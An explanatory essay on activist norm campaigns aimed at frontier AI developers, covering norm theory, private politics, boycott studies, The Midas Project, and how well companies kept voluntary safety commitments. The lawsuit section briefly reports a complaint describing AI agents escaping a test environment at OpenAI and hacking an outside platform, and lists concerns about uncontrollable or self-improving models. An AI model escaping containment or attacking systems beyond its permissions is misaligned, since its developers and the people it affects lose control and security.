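# Norm campaigns aimed at AI companies rather than governments

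## What a campaign aimed at a company is

A company campaign is organised pressure on a named company or industry rather than on a legislature or regulator. Activists have run such campaigns for decades against soft-drink makers, hamburger chains and others. Since 2023, some people worried about advanced AI have tried the same approach on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They ask these companies to test models for dangerous abilities before release, publish the results, let staff criticise them in public, or pause training. The campaigners are trying to establish a norm, a shared expectation about how an AI company should behave, which they hope will hold whether or not a law follows.

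### Norms, laws, promises and habits

Political scientists mostly agree that a norm is a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", the definition given in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998). Because a norm concerns what is appropriate, people disapprove of an actor who breaks it. They praise an actor who keeps it, or do not react if they have come to take the norm for granted.

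Suppose a developer tests each new model before release for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If the engineers do this only because they always have, it is a habit, and nobody outside the company complains when it lapses. If the company publicly commits to testing, it has made a promise, which binds only that company, on terms it chose. If a legislature requires the test, it is a law, enforced by courts and penalties. It is a norm if people in and around the industry expect every developer to test, including those that never promised to, and think worse of one that doesn't. The same practice can be all four at once, and campaigners often try to turn one into another.

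Norms are harder to detect than laws, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for justifications. The United States kept explaining why it needed land mines in South Korea, and they take this as a sign that it recognised the emerging norm against mines, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. By the same reasoning, if a developer releases a model without a safety report and gives reasons for the omission, those reasons are evidence that a norm of publishing such reports exists, but not that the norm works. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately separate a norm's existence from its effectiveness, and the distinction matters a good deal for AI companies, which explain themselves often and at length.

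### The life cycle of a norm

In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, norms pass through three stages, though many never get beyond the first. In that stage, *emergence*, norm entrepreneurs (people or groups that work to get others to accept a new norm) persuade the first adopters, usually from an organisation that gives them a platform. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade military commanders who saw captured medical staff as spoils of war. New norms nearly always compete with older ones. This happened in AI in July 2026, when Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others backed a letter presenting openly released models as the path to safety while employees of several developers were preparing a call for tools to slow AI down (The Next Web, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*,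 2026).

A *cascade* begins once a critical mass of states has accepted the norm, which then spreads mostly by imitation instead of persuasion. The remaining states adopt it because they feel pressure to conform, because they want other states to see them as legitimate, or because their leaders want to think well of themselves. *Internalisation* comes last, when people stop arguing about the norm, as most people have about whether women should vote.

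Women's suffrage is also the best illustration of the tipping point between emergence and cascade. After the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states to adopt it, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including countries without such pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that tipping rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted a norm. The land mine ban fits this pattern, since 60 states supported it by May 1997 and 124 had accepted the treaty by December. They also admit that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when one will. So the life cycle describes successful norms well but is a poor way to forecast whether a young norm will succeed.

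Finnemore and Sikkink think norm entrepreneurs usually need governments to take up their cause. They note an exception in a footnote, citing Paul Wapner's work on environmentalists who lobbied polluters directly, for example over McDonald's clamshell sandwich containers.

The one-third threshold for tipping is not useful when the targets are companies, because a third of five companies is two. The idea of a "critical state" carries over better. Finnemore and Sikkink use the term for a state without which the norm's purpose is compromised, such as a country that makes land mines, though the land mine norm cascaded even without the United States joining the treaty. For a norm against training models beyond some level of capability, every frontier developer is probably critical, since any one of them could build the system the others declined to build. A norm of publishing test results would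 be weakened less by one company's refusal.

A firm can lose its customers, staff and funding to a competitor within months, which rarely happens to a state. Campaigners can threaten a firm with these losses, but the same risk gives the firm a reason to refuse anything that would slow it down. A firm is also subject to a government, so either side may at any point try to get a law passed that adopts the norm or overrides it.

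### Private politics

The economist David Baron named this kind of pressure "private politics". *Private Politics* (Baron, 2003) uses the term for conflicts that the parties fight and settle without relying on law or government, including lawmaking and the courts. In a Stanford Social Innovation Review article the same year, Baron gives the example of a Greenpeace campaign against Coca-Cola over HFCs, greenhouse gases used as coolants in its vending machines. Greenpeace could have lobbied the Australian government or the US Congress to outlaw HFCs. Instead it invited the public to download posters and paste them on Coke machines.

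*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) divides a campaign aimed at a company into three parts: a demand, a reward the activists promise if the company agrees, and a harm they threaten if it refuses. The reward may be no more than public praise or an end to the campaign. The activists themselves seldom have much to give or take away. Baron attributes their influence to the possibility that the public will support them, so they have to put pressure on the company through people it depends on.

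An AI developer has four such groups. Customers pay for the product and can switch to another model. Staff build it, and competitors would hire many of them. Investors pay for the computing power, and this group is widening as Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public. In an amended registration statement of 10 November 2026, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Two days later, four nonprofits quoted the warning against the company in Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

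Rival firms are the fourth group. They matter because, as Baron points out, a campaign against one company changes the competitive position of the others. A rival can adopt the practice the campaigners want and advertise that it has done so, or it can take the business that the target loses by adopting the practice.

Activists have turned to private politics before when government seemed closed to them. Baron's *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* (2016) describes how American campaigners helped bring about the social regulation of the 1970s, then began targeting firms as that kind of regulation declined. Michael Brune, then head of the Rainforest Action Network, said his group expected to create "more democracy in the marketplace than in the government". Some firms were too costly to target or had little to fear, so activists targeted their suppliers and distributors instead.

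Pressuring a company can also be a way to change public policy. Schwartz and Young argue in *Why Targeting Corporations and Government Institutions Can be More Effective* that it can work better than lobbying politicians, because large corporations often obstruct reform and a movement can make it costly for them to continue.

### Why advocates turned to the AI companies

In December 2026, the frontier developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which absorbed his company xAI. These are the five companies the nonprofits sued in November. The list excludes Chinese developers, over whom an American campaign has much less influence.

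Because there are only five companies, a campaigner can follow what each one publishes, name the executive responsible, and at least imagine all five agreeing to something. Some executives have also already conceded much of the argument. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported for the Associated Press that some chief executives support slowing development so that safety measures can catch up, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. A campaigner who meets these executives can spend most of the time discussing what they intend to do about the danger rather than whether it is real.

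Legislation is also slow. Swenson noted that Congress had passed no general regulation of the technology by November 2026 and that President Trump had encouraged the companies to police themselves, though the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections may change matters. Some states did legislate. But in September 2026 the sponsors of what they call the three strongest state laws, in New York, Illinois and California, appealed directly to the laboratories to agree among themselves on a slower pace, because AI was likely to advance faster than government could act (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They added that they did not regard this as a replacement for legislation. Their appeal is fairly strong evidence that the complaint about speed is more than a campaigner's excuse, since all five are working legislators.

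Not every critic of the AI industry accepts the strategy, even among those who campaign against other companies. "We can't trust the AI industry to regulate itself," said Evan Greer, the group's director, in Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Greer wanted Congress to act, and to listen to independent experts and affected communities. Two days earlier, the digital rights group had publicised a demand that the retailers Lowe's and Home Depot drop mass surveillance, so it doesn't object to pressing companies as such. Its doubt seems to be about asking an industry to write and enforce the rules for its own most dangerous product.

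### Four hard cases

The definition at the start of this section depends on who receives the demand. Some cases also require a question from Baron: if the company refuses, is it penalized through the state or through other people?

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures. It appealed to the existing Asilomar AI Principles, under which people should plan for and manage advanced AI with care proportionate to its effects. Norm entrepreneurs often do this because they find it easier to extend a standard their audience already accepts than to announce a new one. The signatories did not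 condemn AI development in general, a point Mila stressed on behalf of its founder, Yoshua Bengio, in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

The letter counts as a company campaign because its first demand went to the companies, which risked losing only public esteem if they refused. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. Of Baron and Diermeier's three parts of a campaign, the letter had a demand, but no particular reward and no threat that the signatories could carry out themselves. No laboratory announced a six-month pause in response.

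Leading developers made safety promises at governments' request, at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. These requests were addressed to companies, but they were not company campaigns, because both sides knew that the governments could legislate if the companies refused. A campaign may begin later, when outsiders press a company to keep its word. The statement by Bores and colleagues is a borderline case. Its signatories write laws, which is a kind of threat, but they invoked only the laboratories' expertise and "moral responsibility".

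*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. Although employees are one of the four groups that can influence a company, the letter is better described as joint lobbying by staff and management than as staff pressure. The signatories asked their employers for nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

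**The lawsuit of November 2026.** On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued the five developers in San Francisco Superior Court. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

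- having AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that matches human intelligence across the board, or surpasses it
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that the companies may be unable to keep under control

The plaintiffs also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance, a harm to the public's health and enjoyment. They want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and barring AI systems from researching such systems on their own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). No court had ruled on any of this by 13 November.

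Much of the complaint reads like campaign literature. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. open with a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environment at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform, then use the executives' own warnings against them. They argue that no other industry may treat "its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable, which is clearly an appeal to a norm. The defendants are companies, and a court is neither a legislature nor a regulator, so the case would fit a literal reading of the definition.

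The lawsuit should still not count as a campaign aimed at a company. The plaintiffs are asking a judge to act, and if they win, the companies will stop because a court has ordered them to. Baron excludes the courts for this reason. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (2016), which he later wrote with two co-authors, lists lawsuits beside lobbying among the public strategies that activists give up when they go after firms directly. The plaintiffs are norm entrepreneurs who chose public politics, though the publicity may well help people who are campaigning against companies directly.

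The distinction between companies and governments as targets affects who gets credit when a company changes course. In September 2026 Florida, which had sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT, asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards in place, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The pause was close to what the 2023 signatories had asked for. The order of events doesn't prove that Florida's motion caused it, but if it did, the credit belongs to a state government and the threat of a court order.

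## How outside pressure changes a company's choices

A campaign against a company is a kind of bargaining. The activists make a demand, backed by a threat and sometimes a promised reward. The managers estimate how likely the threatened harm is, how severe it would be, and what they would lose by complying. If they refuse, the activists must decide whether to carry out the threat, which takes money and staff time they could spend on another target. Managers who doubt that the activists will follow through have little reason to give in.

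### When a company concedes

Let p be the probability that the campaign damages the company if it resists, D the size of that damage in money, and C the cost of complying. A company that cares only about money concedes when the expected damage exceeds the cost of compliance:

p × D > C

If the company also gets a reward it values at R, the condition becomes p × D + R > C, though R is usually small.

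The following example uses invented numbers. Campaigners threaten to persuade a developer's business customers that it tests its models carelessly. The developer thinks the campaign has a 10% chance of succeeding and that success would cost it $200 million in cancelled contracts, so the expected damage is $20 million. If the campaigners want the developer to publish a policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for, and writing one takes $2 million of staff and lawyers' time, it should concede. If they want it to hold back its next model for three months, and each month costs $150 million in lost sales, it should refuse.

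Louder protest wouldn't persuade the developer to accept the second demand. Even if it were certain to lose the contracts, refusing would cost it $200 million, while agreeing would cost it $450 million. The campaigners would need a much bigger threat or a way to make the delay cost less, such as getting rivals to wait too.

Managers don't always follow this calculation. Some share the activists' worries and will concede even at a loss. Others refuse a demand they could easily meet because they don't want to look like an easy target for the next one. If the campaigners carry on after a concession and still have a probability q of doing the same damage, conceding saves the company only (p − q) × D.

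### What boycott research has found

Most of the evidence on outside pressure comes from consumer boycotts. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) covers boycotts of large listed companies that five American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of 144 targeted firms, 53 conceded, according to a Kellogg School of Management summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Boycotts succeeded more often when they drew heavy media attention, and attention had more effect on firms whose reputation had recently declined. Earlier falls in sales made no statistically significant difference. The pressure on a firm therefore seems to come mainly from damage to its public image, and a boycott may work without reducing sales.

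The influence of reputation on companies' choices may be fairly recent. According to the Kellogg School of Management, King thinks the boycotts of the civil rights movement worked because they hurt profits directly, and that reputation became more important as companies came to rely on their image.

*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011), a later study of American boycotts over the same years, measured how disruptive a boycott was by the fall in the target's share price and the amount of national press coverage. Large firms were vulnerable to both, while firms with spare resources were better able to avoid the fall in share price. Formal organisations, public demonstrations and celebrity endorsements all won more coverage but had no initial effect on the share price. The data did not support King's expectation that small, informal groups would do more harm to the price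 because a surprise attack gives the company no time to prepare a defence. Continuing coverage pushed prices down further, so an organisation that is good at keeping a story in the news can hurt investors indirectly, which is a modest point in favour of professional campaigners.

In King's sample, 53 of 144 boycotts, or about 37%, won concessions. A study summarised by strategy+business found a lower rate among 300 Fortune 500 companies between 1993 and 2007, with 47 of 210 boycotts, or 22%, ending in concessions. King also cites earlier estimates that a quarter or more of prominent boycotts succeed.

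These rates probably overstate how often boycotts work, because a boycott that no national newspaper notices is unlikely to enter the data and probably fails. The counts also don't distinguish cheap concessions from expensive ones. In 2001 Toyota withdrew an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem on his tooth, after Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called a boycott. Pulling an advertisement costs a carmaker very little, though Toyota also announced plans to raise its spending with minority businesses by 35%. None of this research covers a demand as expensive as delaying a company's main product.

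Boycotts may also be becoming less effective. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, King has suggested that a firm might do better to "wait it out" now that activists on the left and the right target so many companies.

### Which companies activists choose

Activists don't pick targets at random, so the firms they confront may differ from those they leave alone. In *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, Lenox and Eesley (2009) therefore studied both which firms activists select and how those firms respond. They built a model of a campaign, derived hypotheses from firms' observable features, and tested them on environmental campaigns against American firms from 1988 to 2003. If activists prefer firms they expect to give way, the concession rates above overstate how well the same campaigns would work against firms they passed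 over.

*Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) used data on corporate boycotts to test how a company's reputation affects its chance of being targeted. Sharon Gilad, who reviewed the work for the legal scholarship site Jotwell, describes two competing hypotheses: a good reputation either shields a firm when something goes wrong or is a liability. Firms with better reputations were more likely to be targeted, and so were firms that had made more announcements about their social responsibility in the six months before a boycott.

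King and McDonnell offer two explanations for why activists target well-regarded firms. A firm that advertises its virtue raises expectations, so a lapse is more noticeable and does more harm. Activists also want publicity, and targeting a well-regarded firm brings more of it. Gilad found this pattern troubling because irresponsible firms then escape the pressure to improve, but also allowed for a kinder reading in which activists see through corporate rhetoric.

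Activists are drawn to firms with strong reputations, but in King's 2008 results, these firms held out more often than firms with a damaged image. So the target that brings the most publicity may not be the one most likely to concede.

A developer that presents itself as careful may attract more campaigns than one that promises nothing. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of public disputes over AI systems, describes an activist who went on hunger strike to demand that Anthropic, which markets itself on safety, pause its development of human-level AI. This is one case, and the activist may have had other reasons for choosing Anthropic. But if the pattern holds, executives have a reason to promise less.

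### What an AI company stands to lose

AI developers depend heavily on a small number of researchers. King notes in Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* that bad publicity can erode a company's internal culture and recruitment as well as its reputation. If a few dozen researchers left or turned down offers, that could hurt a developer more than many thousands of cancelled subscriptions. The risk of losing researchers is probably the largest part of D that campaigners can affect, although researchers who own shares in their employer also stand to lose from a delay.

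Campaigners can also put pressure on an AI company through its business customers. Each spends far more than an individual user, so campaigners need to persuade fewer of them, and a customer with its own reputation to protect may not want a controversial supplier. Some companies already warn investors about reputational damage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures about AI, quotes a February 2025 annual report warning that problems in developing and using AI "may result in reputational harm and increased liability exposure". Companies list many risks in such reports, so the warning shows that the lawyers thought of this one, but not that the managers fear it.

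Contracts can also work against campaigners. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, one disputed government contract bars the technology companies that signed it from halting their services because of boycott pressure. The companies would have to break the contract to concede, which makes conceding harder even before a campaign begins.

Outside pressure can have more effect while a company is raising money. A firm preparing to sell shares has to describe its risks publicly just when it most wants investors to feel confident. Critics can use what it discloses, as the four nonprofits did with Anthropic's warning about insurance. Bad news during an offering can also lower the price the company gets for its shares, whereas the same news a year later might only cause a dip in the share price.

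D may be large, but C can be larger. A food company that switches to cage-free eggs pays somewhat more for one ingredient, and it can calculate the increase in advance. A developer that delays a model may permanently lose customers, staff and investors to a rival, and it cannot easily put an upper limit on the loss. The more valuable its managers expect advanced AI to be, the more they will give up to avoid even a short delay.

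The same urgency makes any delay a more serious threat to the company, which gives campaigners possible leverage. If a month is worth $150 million, a dispute that distracts its researchers for a month would lose the company $150 million. But there is little sign that campaigners can cause such a delay. The 2023 pause letter led only to debate about regulation and auditing standards. OpenAI paused in September 2026 after Florida had gone to court, and activists cannot make a threat of that size on their own.

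### The case for professional campaigns

In 2023 advocates used the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, to argue for professional campaigns against AI companies. They drew on the example of animal advocacy groups, which had won thousands of new company policies in a decade, including cage-free egg pledges. AI safety had research institutes and small protest groups such as PauseAI, but it lacked organisations in between, with full-time staff who would press particular companies for years. These staff would start with friendly meetings and turn to bad publicity if the meetings failed.

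The proposal was that campaigners should test their messages, talk to the people they hoped to influence, and learn by running campaigns instead of planning them at length. They should also give some volunteers defined duties and managers, like staff. AI safety had money but lacked campaigning experience, so its funders could pay to borrow experienced campaigners from animal advocacy, which was short of money.

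Tyler Johnston, who had worked on company campaigns at The Humane League, an animal charity, liked the idea but raised two difficulties. The first was that a company's potential losses from falling behind had no limit, though Johnston became much less sure of this objection after other participants pointed out that campaigners could also use delay as a threat. The second was that AI safety had few demands specific enough to campaign for. Companies readily promise to care about safety, but to hold one to outside testing, campaigners have to specify which tests, who runs them, and on which models.

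As a remedy, Johnston suggested that a trusted body certify tests, so that a company could commit in advance to using whatever tests the body approved. Animal campaigners had done something similar when they asked food companies to adopt slower-growing chickens before anyone knew which breeds were best. The companies promised to use the breeds a certifier would choose after finishing its research.

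Another participant thought the comparison with animal welfare campaigns missed the main point. A campaign for chickens asks executives to care about others, but an AI catastrophe would kill the executives and their families too, so they should be easier to persuade. Even this participant doubted that companies would stop without regulation and treaties. Self-interest gives executives a reason to stop only if they believe their company's restraint would make the catastrophe less likely, and they may not believe that if they expect a rival to continue.

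Johnston later founded The Midas Project, a watchdog that applies the methods of animal campaigns to AI companies. It began work in the summer of 2024 with less than $25,000. Its first campaign asked an AI coding startup to test its product for dangerous capabilities, and the startup responded by publishing an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do. This fits the concession condition fairly well, since publishing a policy was easier than doing the testing campaigners had asked for.

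In a funding appeal later that year, Johnston admitted that the group had no strong record of changing how companies govern themselves or evaluate risk. The appeal relied on what Johnston called "threshold effects", the idea that companies ignore a campaign's threat to their reputation until the campaign reaches a critical mass. In terms of the condition, p stays near zero for a small group and then rises sharply as the group grows. If that is right, a weak start is little evidence of what a larger organisation could do. The argument is also hard for a funder to test, because every failure below the threshold is consistent with it. But Johnston wrote that without signs of clear impact, the group would consider closing or changing strategy.

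The Midas Project found it harder to raise money because its work is adversarial and some institutional funders worried about their own legal and reputational risk. It also refuses donations from the companies it monitors and from their leaders. In 2025 representatives of OpenAI came to Johnston's home with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. Johnston said they wanted to know about every former employee the group had spoken to, in an interview that Frank Landymore reported for Futurism. Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a subpoena takes time away from a small group's campaigning, and the prospect of one may discourage sources from talking.

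### Looking better without being better

A company under attack can also try to improve its image without doing what the activists ask. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) studied 221 boycotts announced between 1990 and 2005 and counted "prosocial claims", or public statements about the good a firm does. Targeted firms made significantly more of these claims after a boycott began. The increase was larger when the boycott drew more media attention, and when the firm had a better reputation or had made many such claims before. But firms with both a strong reputation and a long habit of making these claims were less likely to respond, seemingly because they already felt protected.

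Part of the appeal of prosocial claims is that they need not relate to the complaint, so a firm can defend its image without admitting that the activists have a point. After two months of a boycott over the television programmes it sponsored, Burger King bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television".

To see why this option is tempting, suppose the developer in the earlier invented example can now publish either a vague policy or a strict one that includes outside testing. Sums are in millions of dollars.

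| Choice | Cost of the choice | Chance of damage afterwards | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 10% | 20 | 20 |
| Vague policy | 2 | 3% | 6 | 8 |
| Strict policy | 15 | 0% | 0 | 15 |

The developer would choose the strict policy over refusal, but the vague policy is cheaper still. Campaigners can change this by explaining the difference between the two policies to customers. If the chance of damage under the vague policy then stays at 9%, its total cost rises to 20 and the strict policy becomes cheaper. But if campaigners keep attacking the developer after it adopts the strict policy, so that the chance of damage stays at 6%, the strict policy's total cost is 27 and the developer does better to refuse.

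In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Johnston warned that it is easy to push companies "to do more to look better, rather than doing more to be better". The example was a campaign against responsible scaling policies, an early kind of safety framework. Its advertisements quoted AI executives who had said that the technology could go catastrophically wrong. Johnston thought it was good that executives said such things and that companies had safety policies, even inadequate ones. If campaigners use both against them, executives may learn to say less and companies to publish less, while firms that never mentioned the danger escape attention. Animal groups, by contrast, give credit for partial progress. When the restaurant chain Popeyes made a commitment on chicken welfare, Mercy for Animals publicly commended it, presumably without thinking that it had done enough.

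One reply was that the executives deserved the treatment. If they believe their product might wipe out humanity, the public should know and ask why they are building it. On this view, the companies had already betrayed trust by training ever larger models, so there was no cooperation to reward. Johnston agreed that the public should know about the risk, but distinguished informing people from punishing a company for publishing a safety policy.

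A second critic wanted more praise and more punishment at the same time, from different organisations. Extreme groups can make moderate ones look reasonable, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. The critic also saw almost no risk that AI executives would go quiet, because they would lose control of the public discussion if they did. Johnston replied that the radical flank effect may help when radicals demand more on the same issue, but that there was no evidence it helps when they attack the moderate reform itself. In Johnston's experience, activists who called cage-free eggs a scam had only spread the belief that the reform was worthless. The critic then retracted the comment.

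Johnston's distinction seems right, though it rests on one campaigner's experience. The critic's forecast about whether executives would go quiet has so far been more accurate. In November 2026 chief executives were still talking openly about the danger, even though opponents were quoting their warnings in court.

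## Voluntary commitments and whether companies kept them

The safety promises that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 carried no penalty for breaking them, and academics, journalists and campaign groups did most of the checking. These groups can embarrass a company for breaking a promise only if they can show that it did, which depends a good deal on how the promise was worded.

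### The parts of a commitment

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires. To judge whether a company has kept one, a critic needs to know who made it, what triggers the duty, what the company must then do, what evidence would show that the company has done it, and what exceptions apply.

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House, among other things, to publish a report for every major public release of a model more powerful than any then available. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), each report was to cover the company's safety tests, the model's significant limitations, its effects on risks such as bias, and the results of deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. Companies could leave out findings about dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible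 to publish. This promise is easier to check than most because the reports are public. But the companies set no deadline for publishing them, which caused trouble in 2025.

The companies intended their voluntary commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

A small change in how a commitment defines the models it covers can change which companies it applies to. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House redefined the covered models as those more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Under that wording, a company slightly behind the leader owed a report whenever it improved on its own previous best, whereas under the July wording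 it owed none.

How far critics can enforce a commitment depends on its wording. In one clause of the White House document, the companies "commit generally" to several good things, including "protecting children". Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for working with two child-protection organisations, although the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. A critic who accused Meta of breaking this promise would end up arguing about what protecting children means, and Meta could point to almost any good deed in reply.

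The second clause commits companies "to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Salesforce counted its bug bounty programme towards its commitments but doesn't specify that the programme covers its AI systems, so Wang and colleagues gave it no credit. Salesforce can answer this criticism only by showing that its AI systems are covered or by adding them. This dispute can therefore be settled, unlike the one about Meta.

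### What the companies did about the White House promises

In September 2024, Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, said that companies had kept their promise to publish a report with each major new system (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*). Six of the first seven signatories gave Miller their own detailed accounts of what they had done, and the seventh, Inflection, sent a general statement. All of them described tests by both insiders and outsiders, but none used the word "audit".

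Wang and colleagues tried to measure how well companies had kept the eight White House commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and applied them to 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. A company scored a point only if it had itself published sufficient evidence by 31 December 2024. Two of the four researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or about 76%. All four discussed the rest, and they attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

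The mean score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Mean score |
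|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits and safety test results | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Advance safety research and privacy, protect children, empower safety teams | 55% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Have insiders and outside experts probe models for dangerous behaviour | 35% |
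| Society's greatest challenges | Apply AI to problems such as climate change, and educate workers and citizens | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Model weight security | Protect unreleased models from theft and leaks | 17% |

The last row is the most worrying. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta, scored zero on protecting them. (Wang and colleagues' results table has a mean of 23% instead, because it gives Palantir full marks where the text gives it zero.)

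Some of the high scores mean little. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, and most of these got full marks for watermarking because they had nothing to watermark. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall mean drops to about 47%. Every company got a point for joining a forum on AI safety because all belonged to a consortium run by the US government. Every company also reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. A company that wants to sell a model will describe its abilities whether or not it has promised to.

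The 53% is best read as the share of the promises that an outsider could confirm, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed. The companies had promised disclosure in only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. A company with excellent security and a policy of not discussing it would score zero on security. Secrecy is easiest to defend for model weights, since a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. But that doesn't excuse complete silence, because at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security.

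The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the promises. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed that September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the best scores partly reflect what companies were already doing. To measure the effect of the promises, researchers would need to know what each company did beforehand or compare signatories with similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each part of it, which would help outsiders see what had changed.

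Wang and colleagues also recommend more specific wording and promises fitted to each company's business, since it makes little sense to ask for elaborate security for model weights from a company that hardly develops models. They praise an Anthropic web page, which lists what the company has done about each of its promises, as a model for other companies, though they don't endorse everything on it.

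### Asking the companies directly

When companies don't say whether they have kept a commitment, one option is to ask them. In February 2024, at a security conference in Munich, 27 technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a set of eight pledges about deceptive AI-generated content in elections. The pledges included developing ways to identify such content, detecting it on their platforms and being transparent with the public about their efforts. A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the companies had reported.

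The companies had three chances to report. Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024, and 85% gave him at least some information. Fewer than half provided an update for the accord's own website that September. When the Brennan Center, a policy institute, asked all 27 companies for more information in December, 12 replied. Warner may have gotten more responses partly because he asked first, but a committee chair can also call executives to a hearing, which a nonprofit can't. Campaigners who want answers from a company may do well to have a legislator ask the questions.

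The Brennan Center graded the companies leniently. It accepted their claims without verifying them, used each company's best answer from the three opportunities to respond, and excused companies from pledges that didn't fit their business. The chip designer Arm, for example, did not need a content policy. Even so, the reports covered only about two thirds of the pledges on average.

Many of the answers were also too vague to check. The social media platform X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, but described no specific mechanism. Anthropic wrote that it was "in touch" with civil society organisations, and the Brennan Center rated that pledge only partially met because the company gave no detail about how it was engaging with them. Google's answer on media literacy was more specific and included a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers.

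The signatories received favourable attention on the day they signed, including from the Brennan Center, and the accord did not require them to report afterwards on whether they had kept their commitments. Signing was therefore an easy way to look better. The Brennan Center proposed that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, supervised by experts from universities and civil society. Unlike a questionnaire, an audit would also catch false answers.

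### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

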